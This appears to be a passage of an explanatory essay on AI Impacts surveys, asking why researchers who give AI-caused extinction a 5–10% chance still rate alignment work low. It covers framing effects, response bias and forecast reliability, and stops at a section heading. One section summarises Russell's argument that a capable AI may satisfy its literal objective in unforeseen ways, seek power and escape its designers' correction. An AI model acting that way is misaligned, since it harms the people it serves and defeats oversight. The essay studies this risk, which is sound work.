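# Why AI researchers who see a real chance of human extinction disagree about whether it is a priority

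## What researchers said about extinction and about priorities

Since 2016, researchers who publish at the leading artificial intelligence (AI) conferences have answered a recurring survey that includes a question about the chance that AI will lead to human extinction or something about as bad. The typical answer has been 5% or 10%. Yet most respondents have not rated work on the technical problem most often linked to that danger as more valuable than other work in AI, and in 2016 nearly two thirds rated it as less valuable. Explanations for this differ. Some people doubt that the percentages express settled beliefs. Others accept the percentages but hold that the danger is too distant or too poorly understood for work today to do much about it, or that the expected benefits of AI outweigh it. Another suggestion is that researchers do not always act on what they believe.

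AI Impacts, the research project that ran the survey, describes the worst case as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment here means that people survive but permanently lose any real say in what happens. Either counts as an *extinction-level outcome*.

### Who answered

Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, which runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. There have been four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The project writes to every author it can reach from a set list of publication venues. In 2016 and 2022 the list held two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest account of the 2023 round. In the 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler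 and colleagues compared authors from the old and new venues and found their opinions similar, so the longer list probably explains little of any change between rounds.

The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to AI Impacts' announcement of its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The details of the 2024 round come from Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site. AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers in December of that year but published them only in September 2026, so they predate almost two years of rapid change in the field. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues on the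 list.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that the project gives most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which keeps the survey short and still yields an unbiased sample for each question. But in 2023 nearly everyone who took part answered two of the extinction questions. Earlier samples were much smaller. In 2022, 149 people answered the simplest extinction question, compared with 1,321 in 2023.

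### The chance of an extinction-level outcome

AI Impacts has asked researchers about extinction in four ways. In the oldest question, used since 2016, respondents assume that *high-level machine intelligence* will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) added two more direct questions because the old wording seemed ambiguous in retrospect, since a respondent might have ticked "extremely bad" while thinking of something well short of extinction. One new question concerns an extinction-level outcome from future AI advances in general, and the other concerns such an outcome from human inability to control advanced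 AI systems. In 2023 the project added a version of the general question with a 100-year limit.

The table shows these answers alongside those on priority, which the rest of the section analyzes. "Alignment problem" is the usual name for the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people want and not merely what they literally specified. A dash means that Grace's 2022 post or Portfolio's article gives no figure.

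| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect: median | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Extinction-level outcome from AI advances: median (mean) | not asked | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) | 10% (18.3%) |
| Extinction-level outcome from inability to control AI: median (mean) | not asked | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) | – |
| Extinction-level outcome from AI advances within 100 years: median (mean) | not asked | not asked | 5% (14.4%) | – |
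| Society should prioritise AI safety research "more" or "much more" | 49% | 69% | 70% | 72% |
| Alignment problem is very important or among the field's most important | 39% | – | 54% | – |
| Work on it today is more valuable than work on other AI problems | 8% | – | not the general view | – |

Respondents' answers varied widely around the medians. In 2022, by Grace's count, a quarter of respondents gave an "extremely bad" effect no chance, while 48% gave it at least 10%. On the general question, the means are two to three times the median because a minority gives very high numbers. For 2024, Portfolio reports that, with the three direct wordings pooled, 51% of respondents gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance and 26% gave it at least 25%. So "AI researchers think there is a 5% chance" describes the middle of a wide, skewed distribution, not a consensus. Respondents who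 answered zero have an obvious reason to consider the danger a low priority, so the disagreement that needs explaining is among those who gave it a real chance. They were a majority in 2023, when 57.8% of respondents put an "extremely bad" effect at 5% or more. Even among the 68.3% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, close to half gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

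Some of the changes in the table look bigger than they are. The median on the general question doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Grace had already noticed in 2022 that the median sits close to the divide between people who answer 5% and people who answer 10%, so a modest shift in opinion can move it from one to the other. This may also explain why the median for loss of control was higher than the median for AI in general. One person could not consistently give such answers, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, but different people answered the two questions. Wording effects of this kind affect how far the numbers can be trusted, but the typical answer is still well above zero.

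### Russell's argument and the questions that followed it

The puzzling answers about priority come from a separate block of questions. At the start of that block, AI Impacts showed respondents a summary of a short 2014 piece by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The gist of his argument, according to Grace and colleagues, is that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

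People can give a machine an objective only by writing something down or by rewarding something measurable, and whatever they write down or measure leaves out most of what they care about. A system told to reduce a city's recorded crime could do so by stopping people from recording crimes. When the system is weak, somebody notices and fixes the instruction. A more capable system finds ways to achieve its objective that no designer thought of, and it will sacrifice anything the objective omits for a slightly better score. At some level of ability, the designers may no longer be able to fix anything. This can happen even if the machine is neither malicious nor conscious.

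Respondents to AI Impacts surveys accept much of the reasoning when asked about its parts separately. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which of eleven traits at least some leading AI systems would have by 2043, and 82.3% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Respondents were more hesitant about whether systems would "take actions to attain power", the step that makes the argument frightening. It was the only trait whose median rating fell below an even chance.

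Three questions follow the summary. Does the argument point at an important problem? How valuable is work on this problem today, compared with other problems in AI? How hard is this problem, compared with other problems in AI?

The blogger Scott Alexander (2017) gives the full 2016 answers in *SSC Journal Club*, a commentary on the first survey. On importance, 11% said the problem was not real, 19% that it was real but not important, 31% that it was moderately important, 34% that it was important, and 5% that it was among the most important problems in the field. (The 2023 paper uses "very important" where Alexander has "important"; the table treats the two as the same option.) On the value of working on the problem now, 63% ranked it below other problems in AI (41% less valuable, 22% much less), 28% ranked it equally valuable, and about 8% ranked it above them (7% more valuable, 1.4% much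 more).

In 2023, 41% of respondents called the alignment problem very important and 13% put it among the most important problems in the field, a combined 54%, up from 39% in 2016. A majority also thought it harder than other problems in AI, with 36% answering "harder" and 21% "much harder". However, Grace and colleagues report that respondents did not generally think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems.

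The value question combines several judgments, which limits what can be inferred from the answers. It includes the word "today", so a respondent who thinks the work will be vital in fifteen years but is premature now should give it a low mark. It also includes a comparison with other problems in AI, so a respondent who thinks the work is useful now should still give it a low mark if she thinks work on another problem is more valuable. The question doesn't specify who the work should be valuable to, and some respondents may have had humanity in mind while others may have been thinking of what makes a fruitful research topic. The 63% may include low marks given for any of these reasons, in unknown proportions.

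Machines that people cannot control seem to have been a large part of what respondents were imagining when they gave a 5% or 10% chance of an extinction-level outcome. Their median probability for losing control of AI was higher than their median for AI disasters in general. It would have been well below if most of them had mainly feared disasters that don't involve Russell's problem. Someone who gives a 5% chance because she fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus can consistently rank alignment work low, but the medians make this a less promising explanation for respondents' priorities.

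### What "priority" can mean

Much of the argument over these surveys goes wrong because people use "priority" for three different claims: that society should do more safety research, that the problem is important, and that working on it now is better than doing other AI research. AI researchers have responded differently to each.

Since 2022, most respondents to the AI Impacts surveys have said that society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does at present. AI Impacts defines this as AI-related research whose main aim is to minimise the risks of AI systems rather than to improve their capabilities. The share answering "more" or "much more" rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. The 2016 figure is AI Impacts' own, from Grace's 2022 post; the rounded shares in Alexander's commentary add up to 47%.

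Respondents could agree with this fairly easily, because the comparison is with how much safety research society does now. Someone who wants only a little safety research, but more than there is today, belongs with the majority. The definition of safety research is also broad. AI Impacts' examples include making machine learning systems easier to interpret, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification), and policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI, as well as research on long-term existential risks. In 2023 AI Impacts also showed some respondents an example about detecting and reducing bias. This made no significant difference to their answers, which suggests that concern about bias did not explain the support.

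Researchers who want more safety research do not necessarily want slower AI progress. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, about 38% chose something faster than the current speed and about 35% something slower. Portfolio puts both groups at 34% in 2024, with the "much slower" group up from 5% to 9%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a different survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This may reflect a larger shift since 2024, but the difference could also come from the change of survey, so the figures do not establish a trend.

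Asking whether a problem is important means asking how big it is. In 2023, a majority of respondents said the alignment problem was important, though only 13% put it in the top group. How important it looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, 83% of respondents thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% said this of a powerful AI with badly set goals. "Concern" is ambiguous, as Grace and colleagues admit of their 2023 version, since a scenario may be concerning either because it is likely or because it would be disastrous. Deepfakes are already common, so a ranking by likelihood alone would also put false information ahead of extinction.

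Other researchers have asked about worry more directly, and their results appear to conflict. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey with an open question about what worries AI researchers most. Of the 3,718 who answered it, 3% named existential risk. But respondents could give only their greatest worry, so the 3% leaves out anyone who ranked extinction second, and a larger group wrote about losing control of future AI or failing to align it. By contrast, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were a small, hand-picked and unusually senior group, talking at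 length about one particular danger. Both studies can be accurate, because a person can consider a danger grave when an interviewer raises it even if it is seldom the first one that comes to mind.

Of the three claims, the one most respondents do not accept is that working on the alignment problem now is better than doing other AI research. It is also the only one that bears directly on what a researcher should work on, and the puzzle about low priority is about this claim. Survey evidence that most AI researchers want more safety research does not address that puzzle, and neither does the argument that researchers cannot really believe in the danger because they do not work on it.

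Respondents' answers about how much safety research society should do are still in tension with their answers about how valuable that research is. If society should do more safety research than it does, the next researcher to take it up does more good there than she would have done otherwise. If she would otherwise have worked on another problem in AI, then safety work is more valuable at the present margin than other AI work, which most respondents did not say. In 2016, 49% wanted more safety research and about 91% did not rate alignment work above other AI problems, so at least 40% must have held both opinions.

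Respondents' answers can be reconciled in two ways. The extra safety researchers might come from outside AI, or the extra money from a part of the public budget that respondents value less. Or respondents may want more safety research as broadly defined, including better interpretability and better public policy, without wanting more people to work on Russell's problem in particular. The second explanation seems to me the more natural reading, but AI Impacts did not ask respondents which kinds of safety research they wanted more of.

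### Alexander's statement of the puzzle

Alexander set out the difficulty in 2017, when the first results came out. He took three findings. Half of the experts, as he read the forecasts, gave at least a 10% chance to machines outperforming people at every task within ten years. About 40% thought it more likely than not that such machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes many times faster. He reached that figure by adding the 29% who called the argument likely or quite likely to half of the 21% who called it about even. And 70% thought Russell's argument pointed at a problem of at least moderate importance. Multiplying the three gives a rough share of researchers who believe all of it at once, that AI might be soon, superintelligent and hostile:

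$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.14$$

So about 14% of experts ought to be seriously alarmed. But only 5% ranked the problem among the most important in the field, and only 1.4% thought working on it was much more valuable than other work. Alexander guessed that researchers find the danger plausible but see little point in working on it yet, though he also compared them to people who accept every premise of an argument for giving to charity and still don't give.

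He acknowledged that multiplying the shares is valid only if the beliefs are unrelated, and that he had no individual-level data to check this. With shares of 50%, 40% and 70%, the group holding all three beliefs could be as large as 40% of respondents or could be empty. Some of his inputs are also generous. The forecast of a 10% chance within ten years was an average, which can come from a confident minority while most people say much less. The 70% includes 31% who thought the problem only moderately important. The 1.4% figure is the harshest available comparison because it counts only respondents who called the work "much more valuable", and another 7% called it "more valuable".

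Many individual researchers saw a real chance that AI would go extremely badly but did not think work on the problem was especially worth doing. The median respondent in 2016 gave an "extremely bad" effect a 5% chance, which means that at least half gave it 5% or more. About 91% did not rate work on the alignment problem above other work in AI. These shares add up to 141%, so at least 41% of researchers belonged to both groups. By the same reasoning, since 63% called the work *less* valuable, at least 13% did so while giving an extremely bad effect a chance of 5% or more. Sampling error could shift these minimums by some points, because AI Impacts did not put every question to everyone. But the overlap is too large for the surveys to be merely averaging worried researchers who prioritise the problem with relaxed researchers who do not.

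The individual answers could show how far the share exceeds 41%. Grace put a lightly cleaned, anonymised copy of the 2022 answers online and invited others to analyse it, so the obstacle that stopped Alexander in 2017 is smaller for that round.

### Why a probability does not settle a priority

Some readers of the surveys think the mismatch is simply an error by the respondents. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it crazy not to count the alignment problem among the most important in the field. The page also includes the counterargument that a problem's importance depends on having "a reasonable attack" on it, not on its consequences. This is an unusual use of "important", but the underlying point about where a person should put their effort is sound, and a little algebra shows why.

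Let $\Delta p$ be the fall in the probability of an extinction-level outcome that one more unit of effort would bring, such as one more researcher's career. Let $L$ be the size of the loss, and let $d$ be a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a loss at that future date counts compared with the same loss today. The value of the added effort is then

$$V = \Delta p \times L \times d$$

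and the work deserves priority over other work if $V$ is greater than the value of the best alternative use of the same effort.

The formula does not include $p$, the probability that AI Impacts asks about. $p$ is only the upper limit on how much risk any amount of effort could remove. A researcher who puts the danger at 50% but thinks nothing can reduce it has no reason of this kind to work on it, while one who puts it at 1% and thinks a thousand more people could halve it has a strong reason.

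Take two researchers who both answer 5%. One thinks that 1,000 more researchers on the problem would cut the chance to 4%. The other thinks they would cut it to 4.999%. Count only the 8 billion people now alive, suppose that the outcome would kill all of them, and leave discounting aside by setting $d$ to 1. On the first view the thousand researchers prevent

$$0.01 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 80{,}000{,}000$$

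deaths in expectation, or 80,000 each. On the second view they prevent 80,000 between them, or 80 each. The two would give identical answers to the extinction question while differing by a factor of a thousand about the worth of the work.

The figures are averages over the whole thousand, and the first few recruits to a neglected problem may well achieve more than the last few. Some extinction-level outcomes leave people alive but without power, which lowers the number of lives at stake. But the count leaves out everyone who might be born later, which makes it far too low if those lives matter.

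Disagreement about what anyone can do, even by a factor of a thousand, does not fully explain why researchers who agree about the danger have different priorities. Even 80 lives is a lot to save in one career. Suppose a researcher's current work in AI will save one life over her career. For alignment work to save fewer, a thousand additional researchers would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by less than one in eight million, from 5% to no lower than about 4.99999%. Believing that would require remarkable confidence, since most respondents call the problem harder than others and few of them have worked on it.

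Pessimism about progress can therefore justify a low ranking only if it is extreme, or if the alternative is very good. A researcher who expects her work to speed up medicine might value it at more than 80 lives, which would justify the ranking. Otherwise the ranking needs another explanation. She may not really mean her 5% estimate. She may think that anything she did today would be obsolete by the time anyone needed it, so that $\Delta p$ is close to zero for present effort, whatever later effort might achieve. She may give distant losses, or the loss of people not yet born, much less weight than a count of lives would. Or she may accept every term in the formula and still carry on with the work she was already doing.

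## The view that the stated probabilities are not settled beliefs

The mismatch between researchers' probabilities and their priorities would disappear if the probabilities weren't really beliefs. For example, a computer vision specialist who has hardly thought about human extinction might accept $50 from AI Impacts to take a survey that lasts about 16 minutes. Near the end, she has to put a percentage on AI causing an extinction-level outcome. She thinks it unlikely but can't rule it out, and she has no method for working out a figure, so she types 5. If a colleague asked her the next day why she was ignoring a one-in-twenty chance of the end of humanity, she might say she hadn't meant the number as a considered estimate.

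A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI Impacts posted its 2023 results, guessed that many respondents had written 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". He took the published median as an upper limit on what AI researchers think. If he is right, those respondents' priorities don't contradict their beliefs, because they never settled on a 5% chance.

### How far an answer can move

The best evidence for this view comes from an experiment on people who are not AI researchers. The economist Ezra Karger and colleagues reported it in 2023 alongside the results of a forecasting tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the tournament brought together experts on particular threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Karger and colleagues also surveyed 912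 college graduates for comparison. When asked for a percentage, the median graduate gave a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

In a follow-up survey, graduates from the same sample first read ten examples of probabilities written as odds. The chance that a fair coin lands tails is 1 in 2, for instance, the lifetime chance of dying from lightning is 1 in 300,000, and the chance that a random newborn will become president of the United States is 1 in 10 million. The graduates then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median for extinction caused by AI was now 1 in 30 million. The first median is larger than the second by a factor of

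$$0.02 \times 30{,}000{,}000 = 600{,}000$$

or nearly six orders of magnitude (powers of ten). The median for human extinction from any cause fell slightly further, from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000.

This is a *framing effect*, a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question rather than its content. The experiment can't show which part of the new format caused it, because Karger and colleagues switched from percentages to odds and added examples at the same time. Percentages may draw people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, where 2 feels tiny. But the examples may also have lowered the answers, since people who have just read about lightning and presidents have very small numbers in mind. Giving one group the same examples as percentages, and another group odds with more ordinary examples, would separate the two causes.

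The two answers imply different priorities. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, as before, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million deaths in expectation, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 267. At the lower figure, a thousand researchers who removed the danger entirely would save about a quarter of a life each, which is less than many people could achieve in other work. Someone who really believes the lower figure therefore has no reason to treat the problem as a priority, and this fully explains why she ranks it low.

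### Whether researchers' answers would fall as far

Katja Grace, in the AI Impacts FAQ on the survey's methods, doubts that researchers' 5% stands for a far smaller number. Her first reason is that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. The graduates' answers count against this, because their median for extinction from any cause was also 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds.

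Her second reason is better. If 5% means "almost never", it is hard to say what the people who answered 10% or 50% meant. In 2023 about a quarter of the respondents to the general extinction question gave roughly 20% or more. Few people would use 20% to express a negligible chance, so the reading that fits the computer vision specialist cannot explain their answers.

Grace also expects people who think seriously about AI risk to come across other low-probability dangers in the process. If such comparisons reliably lowered people's estimates, the respondents who had thought most should give the lowest numbers. Instead, Grace and colleagues found a median of 9% on the extinction questions among those who had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought, against 5% among those who had given it little or very little. They warn, about a related comparison, that causation could run the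 other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject. Even so, reflection does not seem to bring the estimates close to zero.

The same comparison also supports the sceptic in another way. In the FAQ, "very little" thought means "I can't remember thinking about this", and "a little" means the subject has come up in conversation a few times. The median in this group was 5%, the same as in the whole sample. It would be strange to call these answers settled beliefs when the people who gave them had barely thought about the matter before.

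Nobody knows how AI researchers would answer in odds, because AI Impacts asked for percentages in every version of the question. I expect their estimates would fall less than the graduates' did, because researchers often work with small numbers, and practised forecasters can write tiny percentages when they mean them. In the tournament, the median superforecaster put AI-caused extinction at 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100, while the AI experts gave 0.02% and 3%. But both groups had months to consider their answers, unlike AI Impacts' respondents.

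A smaller fall might not be enough to explain low priority. Suppose that odds would lower a researcher's answer a thousandfold, from 5% to 1 in 20,000. If she also thinks that a thousand extra researchers could remove a fifth of the danger, as the more hopeful of the two researchers in the earlier example did, they would still prevent

$$\frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{20{,}000} \times \frac{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000} = 80$$

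deaths each. On the gloomier researcher's view, that the same thousand people could remove only one five-thousandth of the danger, each would prevent less than a tenth of a death. Inflated percentages and pessimism about progress therefore explain far more together than either does alone. Without the pessimism, the researchers' answers would have to be inflated almost as badly as the graduates' were.

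### Two oddities in the AI Impacts answers

AI Impacts' own data contain framing effects too. For example, the median was 10% for loss of control of AI but 5% for AI in general, even though the general risk includes loss of control. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned them at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions and the gap needs another explanation.

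Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. In 2023, the mean answer was 19.4% among the 661 people who answered the question about control and 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered the general question. From the published spread of the answers, I estimate that the standard error of this 3.2-point difference is about 1.2 percentage points. The means differed in the same direction in 2022.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests the conjunction fallacy as an explanation. This is the tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer claim that includes it. A respondent who reads about humans failing to control AI is given a mechanism, while one who reads about "AI advances" has to think of one. Because answers cluster at 5% and 10%, he puts the "real" median at around 8%. The effect doesn't clearly support the view that the danger is smaller than respondents said. The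 question about control may have inflated answers, or people who answered the general question may have overlooked a danger they would have taken seriously if someone had mentioned it.

The other, much larger oddity is the gap between forecasts about tasks and forecasts about occupations. AI Impacts asked some respondents when to expect high-level machine intelligence, which it defines in terms of tasks. It asked others when to expect full automation of labor, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the dates ought to be close. In 2023 the combined forecasts gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116, a difference of 69 years. The difference was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

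Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason. Respondents asked about occupations had first estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or thought about when employers would adopt the machines rather than when the machines would be possible. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

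Even the task question gave very different dates depending on its format. Half of the respondents named the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and their combined forecast put the 50% chance 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their combined forecast put it 34 years away. Mowshowitz proposes treating 2116 as meaningless except for comparison with answers to the same question in other years' surveys. That seems fair, but his only reason to trust 2047 is that he finds it more sensible.

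Given these dates, I don't think the typical respondent came to the survey with a firm forecast for the automation of all work. The answers about extinction look steadier. Each respondent answered the question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence and one of the three direct questions about extinction. In 2023 the medians for the four questions were 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%, and the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance ranged only from 38% to 51%. Grace takes this agreement as a sign that the result is robust.

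Agreement between the four questions shows that the result is robust to changes of wording. But all four asked for a percentage, so if that format inflates small probabilities, it should inflate all four answers. Agreement between years has the same weakness. New respondents who know no more than the earlier ones may also default to 5%, which would keep the median the same whether or not anyone believes that figure.

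### Who did not answer

Even sincere answers could misrepresent the field if worried researchers were more willing to take the survey. In 2023 AI Impacts emailed 18,459 working addresses and 15% of the recipients responded. In 2024 the response rate was about 10%. One critic in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion pointed out that leading medical journals generally want surveys to have response rates of 60% or more. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, and she used it to estimate that invitation lists as long as hers would get about 10%. Her response rate is therefore normal, but the results can still be heavily biased.

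A researcher's opinions can keep them out of the sample. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received an invitation in 2023, read the questions and declined. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also objected to being told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, an assumption not every AI researcher accepts. He argued that almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and wanted funding for research that would properly assess each risk and benefit.

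His objection to the assumption applies to only one of the four questions about extremely bad outcomes. The other three ask directly for the probability of an extinction-level outcome, without assuming anything about high-level machine intelligence, so a respondent who thinks such machines are impossible can answer zero. Their medians were at least as high as the fourth's. Dietterich's doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer, and Grace doesn't really try. She grants in the FAQ that experts' predictions are often inconsistent and that each must on average be fairly inaccurate.

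Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. A related problem is that an outcome can count as extinction-level without killing anyone. Grace lists this among the survey's real limitations, and she suspects from some written comments that many respondents had something other than literal extinction in mind. A respondent who answered 5% may have been thinking of humans losing political control to machines rather than of everyone dying.

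AI Impacts described the subject in its invitations only as "the future of AI progress", to limit the influence of opinion on who took part. According to the FAQ, about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Among people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end. Few people can therefore have left the survey the way Dietterich did, though others may have recognised the organisers and never opened it.

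Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, but industry and academic respondents gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. This supports a guess that Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face made to Scientific American, that such surveys attract junior people who get less email. People in Asia were also less likely to respond, and respondents who had studied there gave a higher median, 10%, so correcting for that would raise the overall figure.

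None of these checks measures what non-respondents believed, so the survey could still over-represent worried researchers. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad long-run outcomes at least a 5% chance. If such researchers were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up slightly less than half of the field, and the true median would fall below 5%. Response rates differed by about that much between demographic groups, so the headline median is more sensitive to response bias than Grace suggests. But even if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, a large difference given that the invitation never mentioned risk, they would still make up about 31% of the field.

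Grace's best evidence against a large bias is that the median is still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. People who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey because they are worried about it. Activists therefore probably did not produce the 5% figure, but the respondents' lack of thought also makes it look like an improvised answer.

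A skewed sample cannot explain away the puzzle, because the puzzle appears in the answers of individual respondents. In 2016, at least 41% of them gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more without rating alignment work above other work in AI. If concerned researchers were overrepresented, the field as a whole probably ranks alignment work even lower than the published results suggest.

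### Whether anyone should act on such numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make an argument that would apply even if every respondent were sincere and the sample perfect. They point out that governments have to set priorities among speculative dangers and do not worry much about alien invasions. A probability can make speculation look like measurement, which they describe as laundering it "through pseudo-quantification". According to Hickman's summary in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), they hold that forecasts of rare, unique or distant events should not inform policy unless the system is purely physical.

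The exception has a basis that they think estimates of extinction from AI lack. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes. Astronomers can't count collisions that ended civilisations, but they can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested laws. For extinction caused by AI, there are no similar cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from. That leaves personal judgment, and the ordinary way to check someone's judgment is to see how often they have been right.

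Forecasts of human extinction are nearly impossible to check against outcomes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field with extreme stakes and slow feedback on accuracy, where even good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range forecasts to believe, but this has not helped much so far. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. Taking the median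 of many forecasts did improve accuracy considerably, which gives some support to relying on surveys, but a median does not correct errors that most forecasters share.

Narayanan and Kapoor question whether the estimates are reliable, but an unreliable belief can still be settled. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, hardly changed the views of either the specialists or the superforecasters. Both groups evidently believed their numbers, yet their median estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 differed by a factor of about eight, so at least one group must be badly wrong. If a researcher's estimate is settled but unreliable, the puzzle about her priorities remains unless she also distrusts that estimate.

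She might well distrust it. But distrust lowers the value of acting less than one might expect. Suppose she decides that there is only a 1% chance that her original 5% was about right, and a 99% chance that the real danger is negligible. Her overall probability is then

$$0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$$

or 1 in 2,000, which still means 4 million deaths in expectation. To get anywhere near 1 in 30 million, she would have to be almost certain that her first estimate was wildly too high, and the unreliability of forecasts cannot give her that certainty. If nobody can estimate the risk, then nobody can establish that it is tiny.

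Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the 1% in this calculation is one more invented number, and that the same calculation would oblige governments to prepare for an alien invasion. I think this is the most serious difficulty for anyone who wants to use the surveys to set priorities, and multiplying more carefully won't remove it. AI differs from an alien invasion because companies are building it, and because there is a step-by-step argument for the danger, much of which respondents accept when asked about its parts. These differences can justify giving the risk attention without a probability, but they don't establish how much attention, which a probability would have helped to decide.

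Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus and helped to write the tournament report, argues that probabilities for such events can be useful in making policy. Grace defends the survey on similar grounds. She argues that a decision to restrict or rush a technology already depends on a guess about its harms and benefits, and that an openly stated guess is easier to criticise. She asks only that readers treat the numbers as rough. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. These positions differ less in practice than the argument over forecasting suggests.

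I suspect the view explains a good deal about respondents who had hardly thought about the subject and answered close to 5%. Many of them probably had no belief firm enough to affect their choice of research. The view explains much less about those who had thought about it a lot, whose median answer was 9%, or about the sizeable minority who answered 20% or more. Any account of why the field does what it does needs to include these groups too.

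A researcher who takes back her 5% because it was a guess has learned that she does not know the probability, not that it is low. Being asked for odds instead of a percentage might shrink her estimate enormously, while further thought, or a question that names loss of control, might raise it. She therefore has most reason to want a better estimate. Grace and Dietterich disagree about the value of the survey, but both call for more careful study of the risks, which requires people to work on it.

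## The view that the danger is too far off to work on now

A researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of an extinction-level outcome and still leave the problem for later. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 63% of respondents rated work on the alignment problem below other work in AI. In the respondents' combined forecast, the chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist did not reach 50% until about 2061, 45 years away. Alexander read the low ratings as a judgment about timing.

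People who call the danger too far off may mean that effort will do more good later, or that a distant loss matters less than a near one. A researcher who holds only the first view might set money aside now for whoever tackles the problem in 2050, while one who cares little about distant losses would see no reason to. In the formula for the value of added effort, the first view concerns $\Delta p$, the reduction in risk from that effort, and the second concerns $d$, the discount factor. The case for waiting works even for someone who does not discount the future.

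### Why later effort might do more

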